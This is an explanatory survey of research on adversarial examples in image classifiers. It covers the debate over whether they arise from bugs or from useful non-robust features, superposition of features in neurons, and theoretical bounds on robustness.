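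## Evidence that some adversarial examples are bugs

The title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" suggests that no adversarial example comes from a defect. In August 2019, three months after the paper appeared, the online journal Distill published six comments on it, with replies from Ilyas's team. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no attempt failed. Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, who had both been sceptical, independently reproduced the experiment in which a network trains on mislabelled adversarial examples and still recognises real photographs. The dispute is therefore about what the results mean.

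### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) aimed to build perturbations that contain no useful features. He suspected that perturbations made with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) contain some features of the target class. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a dog "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the steps that raise the network's score for "plane" may also make the picture slightly bluer, and blueness is a useful feature for predicting planes.

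To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same photographs, each from different random starting weights. If f is the network under attack, f₁ to f₁₀ are the others and L is the loss, each step of his search lowers

L(f, x, target label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

The first term pulls f towards "plane", and the second holds the other ten at "dog". Turning the picture blue would move all eleven networks towards "plane", so the second term penalises that change. He then tested the finished examples on a new network that had not been used to make them. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which every class gets the label of the next class in the list, and trained a new network on the result. The last two columns show how often that network gave real CIFAR-10 photographs their true label and how often it gave them the next label in the list.

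| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Trained on the examples: true label | Trained on the examples: next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The ℓ∞ budget limits the change to any single brightness value, here to 8/255 of the full range. Within this limit, Nakkiran's examples fool the network they were made for almost every time, but almost never fool other networks. A network trained on them scores below the 10% expected from guessing, because it learns to associate what is visible in the pictures with the wrong labels.

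The second term in the formula rewards any change that makes the ten other networks more confident in "dog", so the search might add features of dogs as well as leave out features of planes. Even so, something in these images overrides the visible dog for one network and hardly any other, as one would expect of a bug.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result in their reply, since their argument needs only some adversarial examples to come from useful features. But they disputed that ordinary PGD merely leaks a few useful features into its perturbations. If it did, they argued, a network trained on the fixed-target set would mostly follow the robust features and give the shifted label, whereas theirs gave the true label more often. In Nakkiran's own runs with ordinary PGD, the network also gave the true label more often than the shifted one under the ℓ2 budget (33.2% against 27.3%), but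 not under the ℓ∞ budget (23.7% against 40.4%). His ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times theirs. Whether a network relies more on fragile features than on robust ones therefore seems to depend on the attack that produced its training images.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no useful fragile features under any reasonable definition. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and starts as either white (every pixel value +1) or black (every value −1). Each value then shifts at random by up to 0.1, and one image in ten gets the wrong label. Average brightness separates the two colours even if an attacker changes every value by almost 0.9.

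Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these squares until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. An attacker could then flip its answer on almost any test image by changing the values by 0.01. To fit the roughly 1,000 mislabelled squares, the network has to memorise the random speckle of each, so its answer must change within very short distances. Without the speckle, all white squares would be identical, and no network could label some of them "black" and others "white". The network learns the correct rule early in training, and stopping after one pass through the data leaves it robust.

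Engstrom's team called the squares a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, as earlier theory had predicted. They added that networks trained on such squares stay robust without label noise or overfitting, so the vulnerability still depends partly on the data. The example proves that this kind of bug can arise, but it is weak evidence of how common such bugs are in networks trained on photographs, because a tenth of its labels are deliberately wrong.

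### Whether the definition is vacuous

Nakkiran considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, so he did not use it for the squares. Under that definition, any function from images to numbers can be a feature. He points out that every robust feature then has a non-robust counterpart that has the same values on all real data.

The squares show how to build such a twin. Let f(x) be +1 if an image is bright on average and −1 if it is dark. Let g(x) equal f(x) when every value lies within the range that the random shifts allow, and −f(x) otherwise. The two functions always agree on real squares, so they are equally useful, with ρ = 0.8 after accounting for the wrong labels. But each image has 3,072 values, and at least one of them almost certainly lies within 0.01 of the edge of the allowed range. An attacker can push that value over the edge and reverse g. This makes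 g a useful non-robust feature by the definition, even though the difference between black and white is as robust as before. The same construction works for other datasets, so we can't learn anything about a particular dataset just from the fact that it has non-robust features.

Goh found a related weakness in features that are weighted sums of pixel values. For such a sum, with weights a and an ℓ2 budget of ε, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, splits the usefulness that survives an attack into two parts:

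average of y × f(x) − ε × (length of a) / (standard deviation of the weighted sum)

The first part is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is how much an attacker can subtract from it. Goh calculated both for the main directions in which CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs vary. The fragile directions were also the less useful ones, so no single direction was an obvious useful non-robust feature. He could make one only by combining directions. One way is to add up many fragile features that are each barely useful: 100 features with a usefulness of 0.05 each, varying independently within each class, add up to a feature with a usefulness of about 0.45. Goh considers this the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other way is to contaminate a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, a loophole that Ilyas and colleagues concede.

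Engstrom and colleagues replied to Goh that they had designed the definition to describe and predict their experiments, and agreed that a more precise one is a goal for future research. Their reply to Nakkiran does not address the charge of vacuity. The charge damages the formal theory more than the central claim. Being able to write down a function like g is no reason to expect a network to learn it. The evidence that networks learn fragile but predictive patterns comes from the experiments, which do not depend on the definition.

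### Other explanations of the relabelling result

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features leak into the relabelled training sets. He took ten weighted sums of pixel values, one per class, from a robust linear classifier and verified by calculation that they withstand changes of up to 0.25 in ℓ2 distance. He then trained a linear classifier using only those ten numbers for each altered photograph.

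With the random-target set, the classifier correctly labelled 23.5% of real CIFAR-10 photographs, so robust features had leaked. With the fixed-target set it scored 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so Goh found no leakage. He compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%. That may understate the leakage, because Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for CIFAR-10 with random targets and 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since Goh tested only linear features. He concluded that the fixed-target result is more reliable and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of its accuracy. Engstrom's team replied that concern about leakage was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target set.

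Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and used it to relabel the training set. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs that the first had mislabelled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the test set.

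Wallace went further, using a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He had it label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures then classified real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace sees all these results as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them, and he argues that adversarial perturbations are just another way to pass on such information.

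Engstrom and colleagues replied that distillation of features is the same as their own hypothesis, since copying useless patterns would not help a network classify real photographs. They also cited Nakkiran's training set, where the attacked network's predictions match every label too. A new network trained on that set learns almost nothing about the true labels, so matching an existing network's predictions is not enough to teach a new one the true labels.

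The wrong labels in Wallace's sets can also hint at features that help to predict the true classes, unlike those in the fixed-target set. When a half-trained network calls a horse a frog, it may be reacting to a green background, which does help to predict frogs. In the fixed-target set, all dogs are labelled "frog" whatever their background, so the labels contain no such hints and anything froglike must come from the perturbation. Wallace showed that learning from wrong labels is less strange than it sounds, but his experiments don't provide another explanation for the fixed-target result.

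### What Ilyas and colleagues did not claim

After this exchange, Engstrom and colleagues listed two claims that they had never intended to make:

- "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs." They note that several papers had already proved that overfitting and high-dimensional geometry can cause adversarial examples.
- "Adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset." A dataset may contain useful fragile features that only some network architectures can learn.

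Engstrom's team acknowledged that readers could naturally have taken the paper to rule out bugs.

### Features that help only one kind of training

In this debate, a feature is "useful" if it helps predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that this test is too weak, because even a meaningless pattern planted in the training images can predict a label. They propose that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in ways other than predicting labels.

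Li and colleagues tried three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to match altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. The team used each method to train networks on two datasets made by Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, one with only robust features and one with only non-robust features. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with ordinary images.

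On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every training method. Non-robust features worked well with ordinary labelled training but kept only 31% under the worst of the other methods. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered a network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while attacking the classification directly lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

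Their results narrow the original claim without refuting it. A method that never sees labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting labels. Li and colleagues also found that the other methods learn fragile features. Images made from the non-robust features of a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 19% with labelled training. Each method apparently learns fragile patterns that serve its own objective. That counts against the idea that these patterns are a basic part of what makes a frog a frog, but a classifier that uses them to predict labels is still using real regularities in its data.

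Such regularities can also depend on image quality. Mouton and colleagues trained medical-imaging networks only on mislabelled adversarial examples. When they degraded the test images, the networks scored barely above guessing on most of the datasets.

### Measuring the share of bugs

Nakkiran built his bugs on purpose, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary attack exploits one. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this. They rely on the observation that networks with the same architecture and training data tend to reach similar decisions even if they start from different random weights. A perturbation that changes real features should therefore affect the other networks too, while one that exploits a blind spot of a single network should not.

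For each attacked network, they trained four more from different random starts and averaged their output probabilities. Their measure, JSΔ, is

distance between the average outputs for the original and altered image / typical distance between the average outputs for real images of the two classes

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a dog so that one network labels it a frog. A JSΔ of 1 means that the other networks' outputs differ as much between the original and altered images as between a real dog and a real frog. A value near 0 means that their outputs hardly change, so the example is a bug.

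The next table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks had a JSΔ below 0.10, a fairly generous threshold for a bug. The attack is PGD with 100 steps, and the budget limits how much each brightness value can change.

| Network | Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks with JSΔ below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary training | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
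| Ordinary training | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial training | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the smallest budget, most successful attacks on the ordinary network are bugs, and at 8/255 almost none are. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, and that PGD tends to alter features when the budget allows. Any perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255, so the bugs are still there at the larger budget. But PGD keeps raising the score for the target label after it first succeeds, and changing real features is evidently a good way to do that, so the percentage of bugs falls even though the network has as many as before.

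Adversarial training makes both kinds of attack harder. Crawford and colleagues emphasise how well it protects against bugs. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, few of the successful attacks on an adversarially trained network are bugs. The CIFAR-10 figures are less clear. At 8/255, far fewer attacks succeed against the adversarially trained network, but more than a third of those that do are bugs by this measure.

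### Random changes and sharp blind spots

The measure depends on transfer between networks, so Crawford and colleagues looked for a difference between bugs and features that could be detected using only the attacked network. During training, engineers usually flip, crop and slightly rotate images and vary their colours at random, which encourages a network to use features that survive such changes. The researchers made ordinary adversarial examples and non-transferring ones by Nakkiran's method, with a budget of 16/255, then applied the same random changes to both.

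About 95% of the ordinary examples still got the attacker's label. Only 4% of the non-transferring examples did, and about 86% returned to their true label. An image that fools a network only in one exact position and colouring probably exploits a narrow flaw in that network. This sensitivity is better evidence of a bug than failure to transfer, because Nakkiran's search was designed to find examples that didn't fool the other networks, but it did nothing to make them sensitive to cropping.

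Cropping every incoming image does not necessarily reduce the total number of errors. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges of unaltered photographs, about a third of the errors they attribute to non-robust patterns disappeared, but new errors replaced them, so the total barely changed.

Crawford and colleagues also found that the loss around a bug forms a sharp pit, so a small random change to the image is enough to escape it. They therefore tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter real features remained at 0.38, the same as for ordinary training, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. Because the method removed many bugs but left the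 features as fragile as before, the result is good evidence that bugs and fragile features are separate weaknesses.

JSΔ still misclassifies attacks on a defect that a whole family of networks shares. Such attacks transfer, so JSΔ counts them as changes to features. Crawford and colleagues also say that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and that their assumption may fail for architectures whose results vary a lot between training runs. They tested only two datasets of small images. To check the link with useful features, they trained networks on non-transferring examples with fixed targets and got 7.8% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 33.4% for ordinary adversarial examples.

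### Fragile features in "robust" datasets

When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on "robustified" images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, it correctly classified 42.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs under attacks of size 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 61.6% at 8/255.

The two studies got different results partly because they used different budgets. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the largest budget that Ilyas and colleagues used in this experiment. Li and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack, and at the original ℓ2 budget of 0.5 they still found robust accuracy of about 19%, close to the 21.9% in the original paper. At 4/255 per value, it was about 12%. Training on the "robust" images does make a network more robust, but only against small changes.

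Clean data would not protect against bugs, but Crawford and colleagues found that bugs account for little of the remaining weakness. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on this network had a JSΔ below 0.10, so most of them changed features. To see which features the network had learned, the researchers used it as the selector for another "robust" dataset. The new images resembled the random photographs they started from rather than their labels, as images made with an ordinary network do.

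Their explanation is that a robust feature can be built out of many fragile ones. An adversarially trained network's picture of a frog contains fine detail as well as an outline, and ordinary training can pick up the detail. The features a network uses therefore depend on how it is trained as well as on the images.

### The case for features as the main cause

Some researchers hold that adversarial examples are definitely features, even after Nakkiran's results. They rely mainly on the relabelling experiment, which is hard to explain if attacks exploit only defects. Their view also fits the findings that adversarial training lowers accuracy and that attacks transfer between networks, but any strong constraint might lower accuracy, and networks that learn the same task could share defects. Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret, perhaps because fragile features are the ones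 people can't make sense of, or perhaps because the constraint improves robustness and interpretability separately.

Theoretical work also shows that some useful features have no meaning to people. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples according to a fixed formula. In 2022 Tsilivis and Kempe used this approximation to find such features from the data and the formula, without training a network. This doesn't prove that practical networks rely on them.

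In the 2026 measurements, ordinary PGD finds mostly bugs at a budget of 1/255 and almost none at 8/255. These results weaken the argument that bugs don't turn up by default, which is based on Nakkiran needing ten extra networks and a special loss to make them. The word "definitively" is therefore much more accurate for the larger budget than for the smaller one.

### Whether people respond to the same changes

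Researchers can also test perturbations on people. A perturbation that exploits a blind spot in one network should mean nothing to a person, but one that adds real features of a cat might make a picture look very slightly more like a cat.

Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate the labels that networks give to adversarial images. In one experiment with 48 possible labels, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that the average participant agreed on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. When they offered four labels that all matched an image's obvious colours or shapes, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.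 Participants seem to have made educated guesses from superficial cues. Most of the images were also abstract patterns rather than slightly altered photographs, so the results have limited bearing on small perturbations.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. One version was altered to make networks classify it as a cat, and the other was altered towards a different class. People had unlimited time to choose the more catlike one. With changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, they picked the version altered towards "cat" 52% of the time. The effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and the answers changed when the researchers asked about the other class, so people weren't just picking the more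 distorted picture. A network that wasn't used to make the images gave the intended answer 85.3% of the time. The researchers designed each perturbation to fool several networks at once, which makes it more likely to rely on features than on bugs. The experiment therefore shows that people are faintly sensitive to some of the features that networks use.

The effect on people is much larger if the perturbation comes from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw altered photographs for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected their answers. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network and an ℓ2 budget of 30, people no longer saw the original animal in about 90% of cases, and they chose the attacker's target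 animal 60% of the time. That budget is ten times the one used to train the network, but well below the usual distance between two natural photographs. This fits the view that adversarial training moves a network from features that people ignore towards ones they use.

Adversarial robustness doesn't make a network categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagree, and asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The networks' 50% average is partly due to the design, because when one network of a pair matches a person's choice, the other can't.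 In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

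## Features that share neurons as a cause of adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues classify features by how well they predict a label and how easily an attacker can reverse them. Their definitions leave out how a network stores its features, and some researchers suspect that this storage causes many adversarial examples. A network may use more features than it has neurons. Features then share neurons, so an attacker can disturb one feature by changing others that share its neurons. Researchers call this sharing superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in networks small enough to inspect completely.

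### Storing more features than there are dimensions

A layer of m neurons outputs m numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in m-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction. To record whiskers in a photograph, the network adds an arrow in the whiskers direction, and a later layer reads the feature back by measuring how far the total arrow extends in that direction. If all the directions are at right angles, every reading is exact, because adding one feature doesn't change the readings of the others.

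But a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 if they coincide. When d features share m dimensions and d is larger than m, the squared overlaps, added up over all ordered pairs of features, come to at least

d × (d − m) / m

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a classical lower bound on the overlap between features. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps sum to at least 400 over 9,900 ordered pairs, so the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is at least 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees.

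Overlap does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features, f₁ and f₂, that are each either present (1) or absent (0), and a single neuron that stores h = f₁ − f₂. The next layer applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right unless the two features occur together, in which case they cancel out and both readings are 0. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. A network that used the neuron only for f₁ would be wrong once in 100. Its average squared error would be 0.01, compared with 0.0002 for sharing, so training that minimises average loss favours sharing.

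With more features, some overlaps are positive, so a present feature makes an absent one look slightly present. Networks can remove these faint false signals by subtracting a threshold before the ReLU.

### How small nudges add up

Suppose 20 neurons store 100 features, and every overlap with the whiskers feature is either 0.2 or −0.2. The network reads whiskers as

ReLU(strength of whiskers + sum of [overlap × strength] over the other 99 features − 0.4)

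An ordinary photograph without whiskers might contain two of the other features, each at strength 1. Their false signal is at most 0.4, and the threshold removes it. Suppose an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, upwards if its overlap is positive and downwards if it is negative. Each change adds 0.01 to the whisker reading, for a total of 0.99. If the effects of the two original features cancel out, the network's output for whiskers is 0.59.

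How much superposition helps the attacker depends on how the budget measures distance. If each feature may change by at most 0.05, an attacker could raise the whiskers signal by only 0.05 in a network without overlaps, about a twentieth of what is possible here. The advantage is much smaller under an ℓ2 budget. The 99 changes have an ℓ2 length of about 0.5, and changing whiskers alone by that amount would raise the signal by 0.5, about half as much as they do. If the directions of d features in m dimensions are as evenly spread as possible, the best ℓ2 attack moves a reading √(d/m) times as far as it could without overlaps, which is 2.2 times for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

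More training data would not necessarily help because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, sharing neurons can remain the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. An attacker also has several chances in a deep network, since false signals from one layer become inputs to the next.

### Superposition and robustness in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues' toy network reconstructs its input rather than classifying it. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximates the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where training sets the weights W and thresholds b. The researchers attacked it with input changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Its vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, but noted that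 a "superposition maximalist stance" could account for many of the known facts.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) test that possibility in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and trained 30 copies on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99 with Elhage's method of attack. The trend had one dip, where the features formed opposite pairs like f₁ and f₂ above.

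Making features rarer also changes the data, so this experiment doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change should make a network look more robust, if anything, because fewer active outputs leave fewer openings for an attack. Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on equally sparse data. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap in the ordinary network was twice that in the robust one. The robust networks also withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

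Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced the effect of adversarial training and asked which features the network drops. He used 30 strong features, with values up to 6, to represent robust features, and 70 faint ones, with values up to 0.2, to represent non-robust features. At all four levels of sparsity he tried, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 faint features and kept all 30 strong ones. An ordinary network kept all 100 at two of those levels.

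The match is weaker evidence than it seems. The attacker could change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length, which is roughly 1 for this data, or about five times the largest value a faint feature can have. That was enough to overwrite any of the faint features, and the network lost little by ignoring them. The experiment also had no labels to predict, so it can't show that adversarial training discards the *useful* non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

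### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis gauged their number indirectly with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a long dictionary of directions and rebuilds a layer's activity from a few of them at a time. They reasoned that the more features a layer packs together, the less accurately the autoencoder will rebuild its activity. They compared an ordinary ResNet18, a standard image network, with versions adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoders could use the same number of directions, they rebuilt the more robust networks' activity more accurately.

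Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions were active in the network's last stage. The average rose from 126 for ordinary photographs to 351 after a PGD attack, as expected if the attack nudges many features at once. A weaker, one-step attack hardly changed the number.

The ResNet18 comparison tests only whether robustness affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. They could think of no other reason for the lower error, but Shi and colleagues object that the measure has untested confounds. For example, a network that ignores fine texture may have less to record, which would make its activity easier to reconstruct however much its features overlap. An autoencoder might also use more directions on any unusual image, adversarial or not.

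Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different answer with another measure based on autoencoders. If p is a dictionary direction's share of the total activity, they define the effective number of features as

exp(− sum of [p × ln p] over all directions)

Ten equally active directions count as ten features, while rarely active directions add little to the count. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the count by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Across many smaller networks, adversarial training tended to raise the count when the task was easy for the network's size and lower it when the task was hard. The count rose by up to 100% with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten.

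Bereska and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do contradict the prediction that robust networks always have less superposition. But a network could still become robust by storing more features in a less harmful arrangement, which would fit Gorton and Lewis's unexpectedly robust toy networks. If so, counting features per neuron is a poor test of the theory. Bereska and colleagues also caution that their measure of features per neuron depends on the autoencoder's settings and is more useful for comparing networks than as a literal count.

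### Predicting attacks and their transfer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoid autoencoders by studying a network's last layer, where the features are the classes and the weights show their directions. Many such layers have more classes than dimensions, so the features must overlap. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet, for instance, scores 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. The团队 first released the work in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

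The main experiments use an artificial task. Each input lists pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A small network compresses the evidence into m numbers and uses them to score the classes. Because the rule is known, the researchers could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

For a given ℓ2 budget, the change that most favours class b over class a is proportional to

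Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where E is the matrix that squeezes the input and w_a and w_b are the directions of the two classes. This attack also alters the evidence for any third class whose direction overlaps with w_b − w_a. PGD found nearly the same changes without using the formula. Their cosine similarity to the predicted ones was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random changes. As Shi and colleagues note, the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition is to blame, since it holds for any linear network of this kind. Better evidence comes from varying the number of classes per dimension. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

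| Dimensions (m) | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In a separate test with one dimension per class, all 1,000 attacks failed. An independent replication in 2026 found the same downward trend, but its figures differed. For ten classes in five dimensions, it found a robust accuracy of 70.5% instead of 87.2%, because it used a more thorough search. The original paper describes that search, but its released code omits part of the procedure.

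The study also attributes transfer to networks storing their features in a similar arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. When evidence for each class occurred independently, the networks arranged the classes differently from one another, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, up to rotation, and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer more broadly to features that networks have in common, but all of these networks learned the same classes from the same kind of evidence, so common features alone don't explain why the transfer rates differed.

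Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern if strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made them use few dimensions. But in a classifier that had first trained on ImageNet and made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, the arrangement of the classes varied at random between runs. Similar arrangements may therefore not explain why attacks transfer between classifiers of that kind.

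Widening the narrow layer made the attacks less predictable but hardly less successful. When attacks could change each brightness value by up to 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability is not a side effect of a network's reduced capacity. The result also counts against overlap in the last layer as the main cause, because networks with little of it were almost as easy to fool. Overlap in earlier layers, which these measurements don't cover, could still be responsible. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. Shi and colleagues say it is unresolved how much superposition matters in ordinary deep networks.

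### Useful features in a faulty store

Superposition doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute over whether adversarial examples are features or bugs. When an attacker gives a dog the fur grain of a cat, the network correctly detects a feature that has changed, but in the whiskers example it responds as if whiskers were present when they are hardly there. Every feature involved may be useful, and whiskers may be hard to fake in the photograph itself, so the failure comes from how the network stores its features. For Ilyas and colleagues, whether a feature is robust depends on the data and on how much the attacker can change the input. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which features it overlaps with. If they are right, arranging features better could make a network safer without losing any predictive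 patterns.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain why a network trained on mislabelled adversarial images still recognises real ones. They suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with each other. The whiskers example makes this plausible, because about a fifth of the squared length of the best ℓ2 attack is in whiskers themselves, and a new network could learn from that part. The remaining four-fifths would help a network with different overlaps much less. Gorton and Lewis did not test the explanation, so it is unknown whether superposition can account for the fixed-target result.

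Superposition would also explain why more robust networks tend to be less accurate, since a network whose features share fewer neurons has room for fewer features. It might also explain why ordinary training on "robustified" images produces a fairly robust network. These images contain fewer features to learn, so the network should have less need to share neurons, but that prediction still needs to be tested.

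The theory makes bugs harder to count. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates bugs from features by whether an attack also affects other networks trained in the same way. By that test, most attacks on Stevinson and colleagues' networks would be bugs when the classes occur independently and features when the classes form a ring, even though both sets of attacks exploit overlapping directions.

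## Theorems on whether adversarial examples are unavoidable

Some theorems limit how robust a classifier can be regardless of how its features are arranged, although a better arrangement might still make a network safer. Their proofs derive these bounds from assumptions about the data and the attacker, without using the classifier's internal structure. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sorts the bounds into those that apply only to classifiers that already make a few errors on ordinary inputs and those that apply to every classifier, including the most accurate one possible.

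### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Suppose it gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. In three dimensions, those errors could sit in a small patch around the north pole, far from most other points. In 500 dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the equator, because the height of a random point above it has a standard deviation of about 1/√500, or 0.045. To hold 1% of the sphere, a patch around the pole must reach down to 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, a height of 0.104. A typical point therefore has to move only about 0.10 to reach an error. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are about √2, or 1.41, apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out.

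The patch around a pole is the best case for the defender, because no other region of the same size is farther, on average, from the rest of the sphere. So for any classifier, in n dimensions,

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

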